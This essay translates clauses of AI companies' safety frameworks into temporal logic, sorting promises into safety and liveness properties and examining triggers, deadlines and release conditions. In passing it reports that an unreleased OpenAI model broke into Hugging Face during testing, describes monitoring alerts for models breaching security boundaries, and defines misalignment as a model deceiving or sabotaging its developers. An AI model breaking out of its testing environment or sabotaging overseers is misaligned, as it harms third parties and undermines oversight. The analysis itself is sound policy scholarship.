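# Temporal logic and the wording of AI safety commitments and capability thresholds

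## What the companies promise, and how temporal logic states a promise

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a company that builds highly capable AI models sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it tests for them, and what it will do when it finds them. Most of these promises involve timing. For example, the company will hold back a model *until* it has built safeguards, or publish an analysis *within 30 days* of a finding. Temporal logic is the branch of formal logic that deals with such statements, whose truth can change over time. Engineers use it to state requirements for programs and chips precisely enough for a computer to check them. Anyone who translates a safety promise into temporal logic has to settle questions that ordinary English leaves open, such as whether "until" implies that the awaited event will happen, and whether a safeguard in place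 on release day must stay in place.

### If-then commitments

In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Holden Karnofsky calls promises like these if-then commitments, an idea he helped develop in 2023. If a model has a given capability, given protections must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to add them.

Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The condition, or tripwire, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may release such a model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting this advice. It may store the model only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.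 A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not release the model, or even keep it, until it can.

Karnofsky presents this as a compromise between people who disagree about the future. Those who expect the dangerous ability soon can expect the protections soon, while those who expect it late or never are committing to little more than some testing. The compromise depends on noticing when the ability arrives, which is hard. The ideal experiment would give determined amateurs a model and basic equipment, ask them to build and release a real weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers mostly run easier tests, such as questions on chemistry and biology, and reason that a model which does badly on the easy task would fail at the hard one. A good score is much weaker evidence of danger, since a model can answer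 the questions correctly and still give poor advice in the laboratory. Karnofsky therefore allows for a buffer, in which the duty begins once tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

The delay clause matters because, when Karnofsky wrote, nobody had a reliable way to stop users from talking a model out of its refusals, and nobody could guarantee one by any particular date. A company that promises to have the protection whenever it has the ability can keep its word by getting the protection early or, failing that, by stopping before it has the ability.

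### The three frameworks

By mid-2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a fairly detailed framework along these lines, and sixteen companies had announced plans for one. Anthropic's came first, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, found that such policies have much in common, including conditions for halting development, timetables for testing and procedures for changing the policy itself. Companies change their policies often, so it matters which version is being discussed.

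The latest known version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026) is 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026. It describes four capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches one if it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known weapons, and the other if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. Another threshold covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily, and give so much access, that sabotage by the systems could plausibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. The last covers systems that can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams, though for now Anthropic tests for that only in AI research.

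For each threshold, Anthropic sets out its own plan and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". This split dates from a rewrite in February 2026. Anthropic now makes its most definite promises about reporting. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose certain risks well beyond those of the models it has already analysed publicly.

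Anthropic still promises to delay in an appendix about competitors. If it has, or is about to have, a model past the research-automation threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed to make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This promise holds "until and unless" Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If instead all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments of their own, Anthropic will delay until it can match them.

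OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. A model at the Critical threshold opens a new route to severe harm, with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In cybersecurity, High includes a model that can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. Critical includes one that can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and write working attacks on them, with no human help.

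OpenAI requires safeguards before a High model is released. A Critical model needs them during development too, and OpenAI says it will halt further development at that level until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, partly from test scores and partly from "holistic judgment". The group recommends what to do, and the company's leadership decides.

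In the summer of 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates back to 2023, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Astra was one reason. Another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), was that during testing a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as Critical, the company's first model at that level. No finished rewrite of the framework appears to be public, so version 2 is still the text to read. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers duties under Californian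 and European law. When OpenAI introduced it in May 2026, the company wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. Version 3.1 adds Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower and cover risks that are significant but not severe. Google also sets alert thresholds to flag when a model may reach a Critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the Critical level, but does not automatically add safeguards. If the model is still far off and the risk is acceptable, the response may include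 moving the alert threshold. Google releases a model externally only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable.

The three texts impose their duties at different moments. Suppose a company finds that a model still in development can carry out novel cyberattacks on hardened targets, and it has no suitable safeguards ready. OpenAI's framework requires development to halt. Google may continue development if it judges the weights secure enough, because it requires misuse safeguards only for external release. None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks.

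### From tense logic to the logic of programs

Classical logic has no tenses. Its statements are either true or false, regardless of when they are made. This suits arithmetic but works poorly for a statement like "the model is on public release". In the 1950s the New Zealand philosopher Arthur Prior built a logic in which such a statement can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday. He treated tenses as operators, so putting "it will be the case that" or "it has been the case that" in front of a statement makes a new statement with its own truth value. Prior wanted to use this logic on old puzzles about time, such as whether claims about the future are already true. The logician Hans Kamp added the operators "since" and "until" in 1968.

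Amir Pnueli, an Israeli computer scientist, applied the idea to software in "The Temporal Logic of Programs" (1977). The usual way to prove a program correct was to relate its input to its final output. That is little help with an operating system, which is not supposed to finish. It has to behave correctly while it runs, for instance by eventually answering every request. A safety policy likewise has no final output to inspect, and the company keeps or breaks it while it is in force.

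Engineers have since written requirements for chips and communication protocols in temporal logic, but nobody appears to have published a temporal-logic version of a frontier safety framework. The companies write in ordinary English, so any formula for one of their clauses is an outsider's interpretation, which the company has not endorsed and other readers may dispute.

### One invented history

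A history, or trace, is a sequence of moments, each with a list of the basic statements that are true at it. Nothing else about the world enters the logic, so the choice of basic statements matters a good deal. The history in the table is an invention. Its moments are months, and it follows one model at one company through six statements:

- *above*: the model is above a capability threshold.
- *unexcluded*: the company cannot rule out that the model is above it.
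- *determined*: the company's standing determination, its own dated finding, is that the model is above it.
- *safeguarded*: strong safeguards are in place.
- *public*: the model is on public release.
- *rewritten*: the company rewrites its policy in that month.

| Month | above | unexcluded | determined | safeguarded | public | rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
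| 2 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| 5 | yes | yes | – | – | – | – |
| 6 | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| 7 | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| 9 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| 10 | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | – |
| 11 | – | – | – | – | yes | – |
| 12 | – | – | – | – | yes | yes |

The model gains the dangerous ability in month 3, but the company doesn't suspect this until month 5 and doesn't confirm it until month 6. OpenAI's two statements about Astra came in the same order, first the suspicion and then the finding. The company puts safeguards in place in month 7 and releases the model in month 8. In month 10 the safeguards lapse, while the model is still available and still dangerous. By month 11 the model no longer has the ability, say because the company has retrained it. In month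 12 the company rewrites the policy.

In Pnueli's logic a history has no last moment, so the table shows only the beginning of one. A company can break some promises for good within twelve months, but a twelve-month record can never confirm a promise about all time.

### Always, eventually, until and once

Four symbols from ordinary logic build statements about a single month. The formula ¬p means that p is not true, p ∧ q means that both are true, and p ∨ q means that at least one is true. The formula p → q means "if p, then q" and is false only in a month when p is true and q is not. With the temporal operators, a formula can also describe other months.

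Some duties apply continuously. Anthropic commits to maintaining the position of Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out its policy. The position must therefore exist at every moment from now on, which is written G officer. G p, read "always p", is true in a given month if p is true in that month and in every later one. (Prior's G left out the present moment, but computer scientists include it.) Taken strictly, Karnofsky's general form is an "always" statement containing an "if": at every moment, if the model is above the threshold, safeguards are in place.

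G (above → safeguarded)

This is false when evaluated from month 1 of the invented history, because the model is above the threshold without safeguards in months 3 to 6 and again in month 10.

Other promises have no date. For the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to such weapons, write policy recommendations and share them with policymakers. The plain reading is that it will share them eventually, which is written F shared. F p, "eventually p", is true in a given month if p is true in that month or a later one. In the invented history, F determined is true in month 1 because the company makes the finding in month 6. From month 11 onward, we can't tell from the table whether F determined is true, because the company might make a new finding in month 13 or any later month.

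"Until" links two statements, and it comes in two strengths. Strong until, p U q, requires that q does come, now or later, and that p is true in every month before it does. OpenAI supplied a good specimen in April 2025, when it wrote that it had no Critical models and that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". On the natural reading no model is Critical up to the update, and an update does come:

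¬critical U updated

OpenAI then designated Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026, apparently before finishing the rewrite. If so, the formula is false, and no later publication can make it true. Because OpenAI had stated only an expectation, this would be a wrong forecast rather than a broken promise.

Weak until, p W q, drops the requirement that q ever comes. It is true if p U q is true, or if p simply holds for good: (p U q) ∨ G p. An older version of Anthropic's policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), contains a promise that fits it, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm "unless" Anthropic has put in place measures that keep the risk acceptable. On one reading, for deployment:

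¬deployed W protected

A company that never finds adequate measures and never deploys such a model has kept this promise. If the promise used U instead of W, the company would have broken it, because it would also have promised to find those measures eventually. No company can honestly guarantee that its research will succeed, which is a reason to read most policy uses of "until" as weak. OpenAI's instruction to halt development at the Critical level "until" it has specified safeguards makes sense as a halt that could last forever.

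Both forms of "until" have a property that is easy to miss in English: once q has come, they demand nothing more. OpenAI writes that it does not deploy High models until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. One reading of that sentence is ¬public W safeguarded. Applied to the invented history it is true in month 1, since the model stays unreleased through month 6 and the safeguards arrive in month 7. The lapse in month 10 makes no difference to it. A reader who thinks that the company has plainly broken its word in month 10 has a different formula in mind:

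G ((above ∧ public) → safeguarded)

Under this second reading, month 10 is the only breach. OpenAI's wording elsewhere comes close to that. OpenAI says that if it finds reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the information and review whether the safeguards suffice. This is a continuing duty to review the safeguards, but not a duty to withdraw the model.

The remaining operator refers to the past. O p, "once p", is true in a given month if p is true in that month or was true in some earlier one. Google's threshold for the acceleration of AI research needs this operator, because a model reaches the level when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has sped up substantially as a result. In symbols the level is O accelerated, where *accelerated* is true in any month in which the model's use has that effect. After a statement of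 this form becomes true, it stays true, so a model that has met the definition still meets it after Google retrains it or retires it, or after progress slows. Google words its next level in the present tense, as a model that "can fully automate" the work of any of Google's teams of AI researchers, so a model could stop meeting it. In months 11 and 12 of the invented history, *above* is false and O above is still true. By then a company is free of a duty that depends on *above*, but it will never be free of one that depends on O above.

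## Safety properties and liveness properties

If a company promises to have safeguards whenever its model is above a threshold, and then spends a month above the threshold without them, nothing it does later can undo the violation. If a company promises to share its policy recommendations eventually, and has shared nothing so far, it can still keep its promise by sharing them later. An outside observer sees only a finite stretch of a company's history, which can be enough to establish that the first promise was broken but not the second.

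Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction between safety and liveness properties in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), a paper on programs in which several processes run at once. A safety property is a statement that something will not happen. In one of Lamport's examples, a producer puts messages into a buffer of limited size and a consumer takes them out. Lamport proves the safety property that the producer never adds a message to a full buffer and the consumer never removes one from an empty buffer. A liveness property is a statement that something must happen, for instance that a program will stop if its input is correct.

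Proofs of liveness need an extra assumption. Lamport's basic setup allows the machine to run one process at every step while the other waits forever. This doesn't threaten a safety property, because a process that never runs can't violate it, but Lamport has to rule it out before proving that anything will get done. Similarly, an outsider who studied a company's release procedure could become fairly confident that the company will never release an unreviewed model. To be confident that the company will finish a research project, the outsider would also have to believe that it will keep paying people to work on the project.

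### Bad prefixes

"Will not happen" and "must happen" are loose descriptions. A promise to keep safeguards running seems to fit both, since the safeguards must continue and must not lapse. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave definitions that settle such cases. They treat a requirement as the set of infinite histories that satisfy it, and ask what a finite beginning of a history can rule out.

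If a history breaks a safety property, then some finite beginning of it has already done the damage, whatever comes next. Computer scientists now call such a beginning a bad prefix. Let σ be an infinite history, σᵢ its first i moments, and β any infinite continuation, and read ⊨ as "satisfies". A requirement P is a safety property if, for every σ that doesn't satisfy P, there is an i such that no continuation of σᵢ satisfies P:

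∀σ (σ ⊭ P → ∃i ∀β (σᵢβ ⊭ P))

A liveness property has no bad prefixes at all. Whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still satisfy it. With α for any finite history:

∀α ∃β (αβ ⊨ P)

By these definitions, a promise to keep safeguards running (G safeguarded) is a safety property, because the first month without them completes a bad prefix, a history that no later events can repair.

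Only the trivial requirement that every history satisfies is both a safety property and a liveness property. Any history that violates a safety property has a bad prefix, and a liveness property can't have bad prefixes.

The definitions take every continuation into account, including absurd ones. Under them, a company that has gone bankrupt and dismissed its staff could still come back in thirty years and publish its policy recommendations. A clause therefore counts as a liveness property because of its form, even if the company has no realistic chance of keeping it.

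The strict version of Karnofsky's if-then commitment, G (above → safeguarded), is a safety property. In the invented history, the company can still keep the promise after month 2. In month 3 the model is above the threshold without safeguards, so months 1 to 3 are the shortest bad prefix, which ends two months before the company suspects anything. Neither the safeguards that arrive in month 7 nor the lapse in month 10 changes the result, because the formula is already false. Since the formula has only two values, it doesn't distinguish a company with five bad months (3 to 6, and 10) from a company with one, and anyone who considers the first worse has to count the months separately.

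For the narrower promise about models on public release, the shortest bad prefix runs to month 10.

### "Safety" here does not mean AI safety

"The model is always on sale", written G public, is a safety property because a single day off the market completes a bad prefix. Suppose the company in the invented history had promised this to its customers in month 8. When the safeguards lapse in month 10, withdrawing the model would be the cautious choice, but it would violate a safety property. "The company will eventually repair its safeguards" is a liveness property, although people would normally call it an AI safety commitment.

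Lamport borrowed the words "safety" and "liveness" from the theory of Petri nets, which are diagrams for modelling processes. Lamport later wrote, in a note on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, that the words have "similar but formally very different meanings" in that theory. In a retrospective, Lamport describes safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do. This description is less likely to mislead, because "allowed" doesn't suggest anything about danger.

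### Splitting "until" in two

Some requirements belong to neither class. Strong until, p U q, can fail in two ways. If p stops before q has come, the history has a bad prefix. If p goes on forever and q never comes, it has none, because at every moment q might still come. Alpern and Schneider proved that every requirement, however complicated, is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. For strong until, weak until is the safety part and "eventually" is the liveness part:

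p U q = (p W q) ∧ F q

OpenAI's failed forecast, ¬critical U updated, shows why the split is useful. The safety part, ¬critical W updated, failed when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, apparently before finishing the rewrite. OpenAI can still satisfy the liveness part, F updated, at any time by publishing the rewrite.

To prove this for any requirement P, let the safety part allow exactly those histories that contain no bad prefix for P, and let the liveness part allow exactly those that satisfy P or contain a bad prefix. A history that both parts allow has no bad prefix, so it must satisfy P. The second part is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation that it allows. If the beginning is a bad prefix for P, every continuation is allowed. If it isn't, then by definition some continuation satisfies P and is therefore allowed.

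Applied to strong until, this recipe again gives weak until as the safety part. The liveness part is F (¬p ∨ q), meaning that at some moment p fails or q holds, which is slightly weaker than F q. Either liveness part gives the same requirement when combined with weak until, because weak until forbids p to fail before q holds, so q must eventually hold in both cases. A requirement can therefore be split in more than one way, and the drafter may choose the version that is easier to read.

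### Nine clauses, sorted

The table classifies nine clauses from the three frameworks. Each formula is an outsider's simplified reading of a clause, and another reading could change the clause's class. Anthropic's clauses come from version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026.

| Company | Clause, in plain words | One reading | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Release a model externally only after the company's governance body has accepted the remaining risk | G (released → O accepted) | Safety |
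| OpenAI | Halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards | G (critical → (halted W specified)) | Safety |
| Anthropic | Keep protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as today's | G baseline | Safety |
| Anthropic | Keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals, in print | G roadmap | Safety |
| Anthropic | Never use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public | G ¬gagged | Safety |
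| OpenAI | Review the tracked categories of risk periodically | G F reviewed | Liveness |
| Anthropic | Investigate staff reports that the company may have broken its policy | G (reported → F investigated) | Liveness |
| Anthropic | Complete ambitious research projects on security | F completed | Liveness |
| Anthropic | Work toward a practice of public external review | F practice | Liveness, if it binds to an outcome |

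The halt clause is a safety property only if "until" is weak. With strong until it would fall into neither class.

The clause on today's protections is ambiguous in another way. These protections include filters that screen users' conversations with the model, rewards for outsiders who find ways past them, and security controls. Anthropic writes that the details may change, but "we will maintain equally or more robust measures over time". The formula G baseline uses a fixed standard, today's protections. The sentence could also mean that the standard rises with every improvement, so that the company may never return to weaker protections. If the company strengthened its filters in March and returned to the old ones in June, it would keep the promise under the fixed standard but break it under the rising one. Both readings are safety properties, so under either one a reader can say exactly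 when a breach occurs.

A program that does nothing usually satisfies its safety properties. Some safety clauses in the table can also be met by doing nothing. For example, a company with no models on release can't release one improperly. But a company that stopped working would soon break its promise to keep up its protections, since attackers keep finding new ways around them. Keeping that promise is hard work, but it is still a safety property because any lapse happens at a specific time.

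A promise of periodic review is an unusual liveness property because no single event fulfils it. The formula G F reviewed means that at every moment another review still lies ahead, so a company that has held ten reviews could still break the promise by never holding an eleventh. Alpern and Schneider point out that the good thing in a liveness property can be an endless series like this, whereas the bad thing in a safety property always happens at an identifiable point. Google's framework promises a periodic review in its introduction and a review "at least once a year" further on. The yearly promise is a safety property because it has a deadline.

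The clause on staff reports has a form that Alpern and Schneider call "leads-to", meaning that whenever one kind of event occurs, another kind eventually follows. The formula in the table, G (reported → F investigated), is slightly too weak. It is true even if staff file five reports and the company then investigates only one of them, because an investigation followed each report. A careful drafter would use separate "reported" and "investigated" statements for each report. The formula also leaves out the word "promptly", which appears in the actual clause.

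Knowing the class of a clause also helps decide what evidence to ask for. To prove that a program has a safety property, one shows that it starts in an acceptable state and that no single step can take it from an acceptable state to an unacceptable one. To prove a liveness property, one looks for a quantity that keeps falling and can't fall forever, such as the number of tasks left to do. A company can offer rough equivalents of both. If nobody can release a model without a signature from the governance body, that is a reason to expect Google's release clause to hold. For a research project, the useful evidence would instead be a list of remaining milestones that keeps getting shorter.

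### "Strive", "aim" and "work toward"

A liveness property requires an outcome but sets no deadline. A history in which Anthropic never completes its security projects violates F completed, although the violation doesn't happen on any particular day. If a clause uses a verb like "strive" or "aim", it may be impossible to describe any course of events that would violate it, because a company can strive for an outcome without achieving it.

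The last row of the table is a borderline case. Anthropic will "work toward" a practice of having outside organisations review its Risk Reports and publish their comments. F practice treats this as a promise that the practice will eventually exist. But if the company discussed external review in good faith for ten years, tried a few arrangements and never established the practice, many readers would say it had kept its promise. For them the right formula is something like G working, where *working* is true in any month in which the company is making an effort. This is a safety property, since one idle month would complete a bad prefix, but it is of little use to an outsider because the policy doesn't specify how much effort counts. As a firm minimum, Anthropic will complete a full external review whenever a Risk Report covers a model past the research-automation threshold and is so heavily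 redacted that readers of the public version couldn't judge its conclusions.

Soft verbs can weaken prohibitions too. Anthropic will "strive to avoid" making its Roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. The first such change would be a breach if "strive to" were removed, but as written, the company could make the change and maintain that it had tried not to. Google "aims" to share relevant information with governments when a model at a Critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, which is about the most serious situation in its framework. For models with Critical biological capabilities, OpenAI's list of safeguards includes contributing towards better public policy and pandemic preparedness, and one briefing paper would count as a contribution even if no policy improved.

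OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, is more open about its status. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable, and OpenAI describes such cases as "an aspirational north star we are building towards". That wording does not promise F built, meaning that the cases will eventually be built. Anthropic is similarly open in places. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it promises "a significant effort" to match it but adds that it will not necessarily delay development. It also says the goals in its Roadmap are "not hard commitments", though it does promise to maintain the Roadmap and publish updates on whether it has met them.

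Such wording has a good defence, which is that companies don't fully control the results. Whether a filter holds depends partly on attackers, and whether a research project succeeds depends partly on nature. A company that promises results it can't control is either careless or counting on readers to discount the promise, while "we will try" is at least accurate. The defence is weaker for Google's "aim", because a company can nearly always tell a government about a dangerous model if it chooses to. A list of exceptions would cover cases where secrecy or security prevents this.

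### Promises with no date

Suppose someone accuses Anthropic of having broken F shared, its plan to share policy recommendations with policymakers, on a particular date. If the accusation were right, the company's history up to that date would be a bad prefix. But Anthropic could share the recommendations the next day, and the resulting history would satisfy F shared. The same is true for any other date, so a company that never acts breaks such a promise without breaking it on any particular date.

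Two undated promises can contradict each other. "One day the company will put the model on public release for good" and "one day it will withdraw the model for good" are both liveness properties, and no history satisfies the two together. A company that made both promises would be certain to break at least one, but an observer could never say that it had already done so. By contrast, if every clause of a policy is a safety property, the whole policy is too, and it fails as soon as any clause does.

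In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI can be built safely and adds in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". If *unsafe* means that the company believes AI can't be built safely, the strict reading is G (unsafe → stopped). This is a safety property, and it requires the company to have stopped in any month in which it holds that belief. The looser reading, G (unsafe → F stopped), is a liveness property. It would let a company train new models for years after changing its mind, as long as it eventually stopped. Amodei surely didn't mean that, but his sentence doesn't rule it out because it sets no deadline.

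One objection is that people don't read promises this way. Someone who says "I'll pay you back" and hasn't done so after ten years has broken a promise, even though they could still pay. Listeners assume a reasonable deadline, and courts in England and the United States generally do the same for contracts that name no date.

This is correct about English, and it means that F is often the wrong translation. People usually hear "within a reasonable time", which contains a deadline and is therefore a safety property. The reply works well when people know roughly how long the promised work should take. Most people would agree that a company that promises to investigate staff reports "promptly" has failed if it hasn't begun after a year. The reply works badly for research. Anthropic describes its security projects as "moonshot" efforts to reach unprecedented protection against the world's best-resourced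 attackers. A supporter could reasonably allow five years for that, and a critic only one. The policy gives no basis for choosing between these figures, and a voluntary policy usually has no judge to decide.

A company can set the deadline itself. Anthropic's policy gives no date for its plan to become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find them. In February 2026 the company added a narrower version of this goal to its Roadmap, covering only filters against chemical and biological weapons, with a target date of 1 January 2027. It expressed only "moderate confidence" and warned that progress on a research problem may be hard to predict. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the narrower goal on 6 October, almost three months early. If the work had continued into 2028, the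 company would clearly have missed the Roadmap's target, but the policy alone would have left room to argue about whether it was late.

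## If-then commitments: what starts the duty and what ends it

Duties in the three frameworks often begin when a condition comes true, such as a model reaching a certain level of ability. Few fall due on a calendar date. The condition that starts a duty is its trigger, and the condition that ends it is its release condition. In OpenAI's clause on Critical models, for example, the trigger is that a model is Critical, the duty is to halt its further development, and the release condition is that OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

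A company and its critics can agree about which safeguards a model has but disagree about whether the company kept its promise, because they read the trigger differently. Something like this happened in February 2026, when a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

### States and events

"When" can introduce a state or an event as the trigger for a duty. In "when it rains, keep the windows shut", the trigger is a state, and the duty applies as long as it rains. In "when the alarm sounds, leave the building", the trigger is an event, and the duty arises only at the moment the alarm starts.

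OpenAI adopted both event-triggered and state-triggered rules in August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule triggered by an event, an alert from a monitoring system that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a state-triggered pause in any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. The pause applies to each piece of work for as long as that work fails to meet the controls.

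A duty triggered by a state doesn't need a separate release condition, because the duty ends when the state ends. An event is over at once, so if an event is the trigger, the drafter must also specify how long the duty lasts. OpenAI's description of the alert rule covers when to pause an activity but not when to resume it.

For an event trigger in the invented history, let *crossing* be true only in a month when *above* becomes true, which here is month 3. Suppose the company adopts its policy in month 4. A duty triggered by *above* would apply immediately, but one triggered by *crossing* would apply to this model only if it lost the ability and regained it, because the first crossing came before the policy. A drafter can cover such models by treating the policy's first day as a crossing for every model already above the threshold.

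### "Not before" and "after"

A policy can connect a dangerous ability to safeguards in two ways. A precedence requirement forbids one thing to happen before another, as in "no release before safeguards exist". A response requirement makes one thing follow another, as in "after the crossing, add safeguards". With *crossing* as the trigger, they look like this:

Precedence: G (crossing → (¬public W safeguarded))

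Response: G (crossing → F safeguarded)

Neither precedence nor response implies the other. A company that never builds safeguards and never releases the model satisfies precedence but violates response. A company that releases the model in month 3 and adds safeguards in month 7 satisfies response, although the public has had an unprotected dangerous model for four months. Precedence prevents this exposure. Response requires the company to build the safeguards, but without a deadline it doesn't limit how long the exposure lasts.

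OpenAI's framework bars the release of a High model before its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI also promises to begin work on safeguards if a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", even without a formal finding. This response requirement takes effect usefully early, but the duty is light because OpenAI promises only to start the work.

Precedence clauses also have to specify which events they pair. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing "any" frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. The sensible reading is that each run needs its own documentation. A single formula for the whole company, ¬running W documented, would allow every later run once the first set of documents existed.

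### One history, two verdicts

The precedence formula has the same weakness as the simpler ¬public W safeguarded, because its duty ends once safeguards are in place. In the invented history, that happens in month 7. When the safeguards lapse in month 10, the lapse breaches only the continuing promise to have safeguards whenever the model is both above the threshold and publicly released.

Changing only the trigger makes the lapse a breach of the precedence promise. In G (above → (¬public W safeguarded)), the duty starts again every month the model is above the threshold. When it starts again in month 10, the model is public and the safeguards are gone, so the company is immediately in breach.

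With this repair, a harmless release can count as a breach. Suppose that in month 7 the company instead retrains the model so that the dangerous ability disappears, builds no safeguards, and releases the harmless model in month 8. Under both "until" formulas, this is a breach, because only safeguards can end the duty.

| Reading | Original history | Retrained in month 7, released in month 8 |
|---|---|---|
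| G (crossing → (¬public W safeguarded)) | No breach | Breach in month 8 |
| G (above → (¬public W safeguarded)) | Breach in month 10 | Breach in month 8 |
| G ((above ∧ public) → safeguarded) | Breach in month 10 | No breach |

The missing piece is a second release condition, which lets the duty end if the model loses the ability:

G (above → (¬public W (safeguarded ∨ ¬above)))

This formula is equivalent to the last row of the table. If the model is ever above the threshold, public and without safeguards in the same month, the duty that starts in that month fails at once. Conversely, if the duty fails, the model has gone public before either release condition came true, so in that month it is above the threshold, public and without safeguards. A drafter who wants continuous protection can therefore leave out "until" and write "whenever".

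### OpenAI's clauses on High and Critical models

OpenAI requires safeguards before a High model is released, but its wording differs by category. For biology and chemistry, it requires safeguards against misuse "before external deployment", and for cybersecurity, "for external deployment". Read literally, the first is a precedence requirement, which a company meets once, while the second suggests safeguards that last throughout deployment. OpenAI probably meant the same thing by both, but a lapse like the one in month 10 would breach only the second.

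High cyber capability also brings two duties that don't depend on a public release. OpenAI must have security controls, and it must have safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their work.

For Critical models, the framework restricts development in two different ways. The halt ends once OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, but a separate clause requires the safeguards themselves during development:

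G (critical → (halted W specified))

G ((critical ∧ developing) → safeguarded)

Suppose OpenAI finds a model Critical on Monday, and on Friday approves a description of safeguards that will take a year to build. The halt clause alone would let development resume on Friday, but the other clause would still forbid it until the safeguards worked. Quoting only the halt clause therefore makes the framework look weaker than it is.

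The safeguards clause may also apply before the halt. OpenAI extends its requirement for extra safeguards during development to models "forecasted to reach" Critical capability, whereas the halt applies to models that have reached it. If the forecasts were accurate and the safeguards were ready before a model reached Critical capability, OpenAI would never need to halt.

### Does a pause include a promise to build safeguards?

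The halt clause, read with weak until, would let a company stop work on a Critical model, disband the team designing the safeguards and move everyone to other products. Read with strong until, it would also require the company to finish specifying the safeguards.

The weak reading gives the public most of the protection it wants, since a model that nobody develops further doesn't become more capable. But the weak reading doesn't protect the existing copy from theft, so that requires a separate duty. If outsiders also want the company to invent safeguards that others could use, they should ask for that separately too. OpenAI's promise to start work on safeguards is a modest version of this last duty.

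A pause that lasts forever is probably a smaller worry than one that ends with weak safeguards. A company with an expensive model on hold has strong commercial reasons to finish the safeguards, and equally strong reasons to accept weak ones. The release condition therefore matters more than whether "until" is strong or weak. In August 2026 OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run remained on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". One encouraging test result would be more evidence, and the announcement doesn't specify how much would be enough. It is much clearer about other paused work, which may resume once OpenAI has moved it to systems that meet the new security requirements. Someone with access could check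 that for each piece of work.

A release condition can also be unrelated to safeguards. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead ends if it stops believing it has one, so a competitor's progress can end the delay even if the model is still as dangerous.

### Promises kept at no cost

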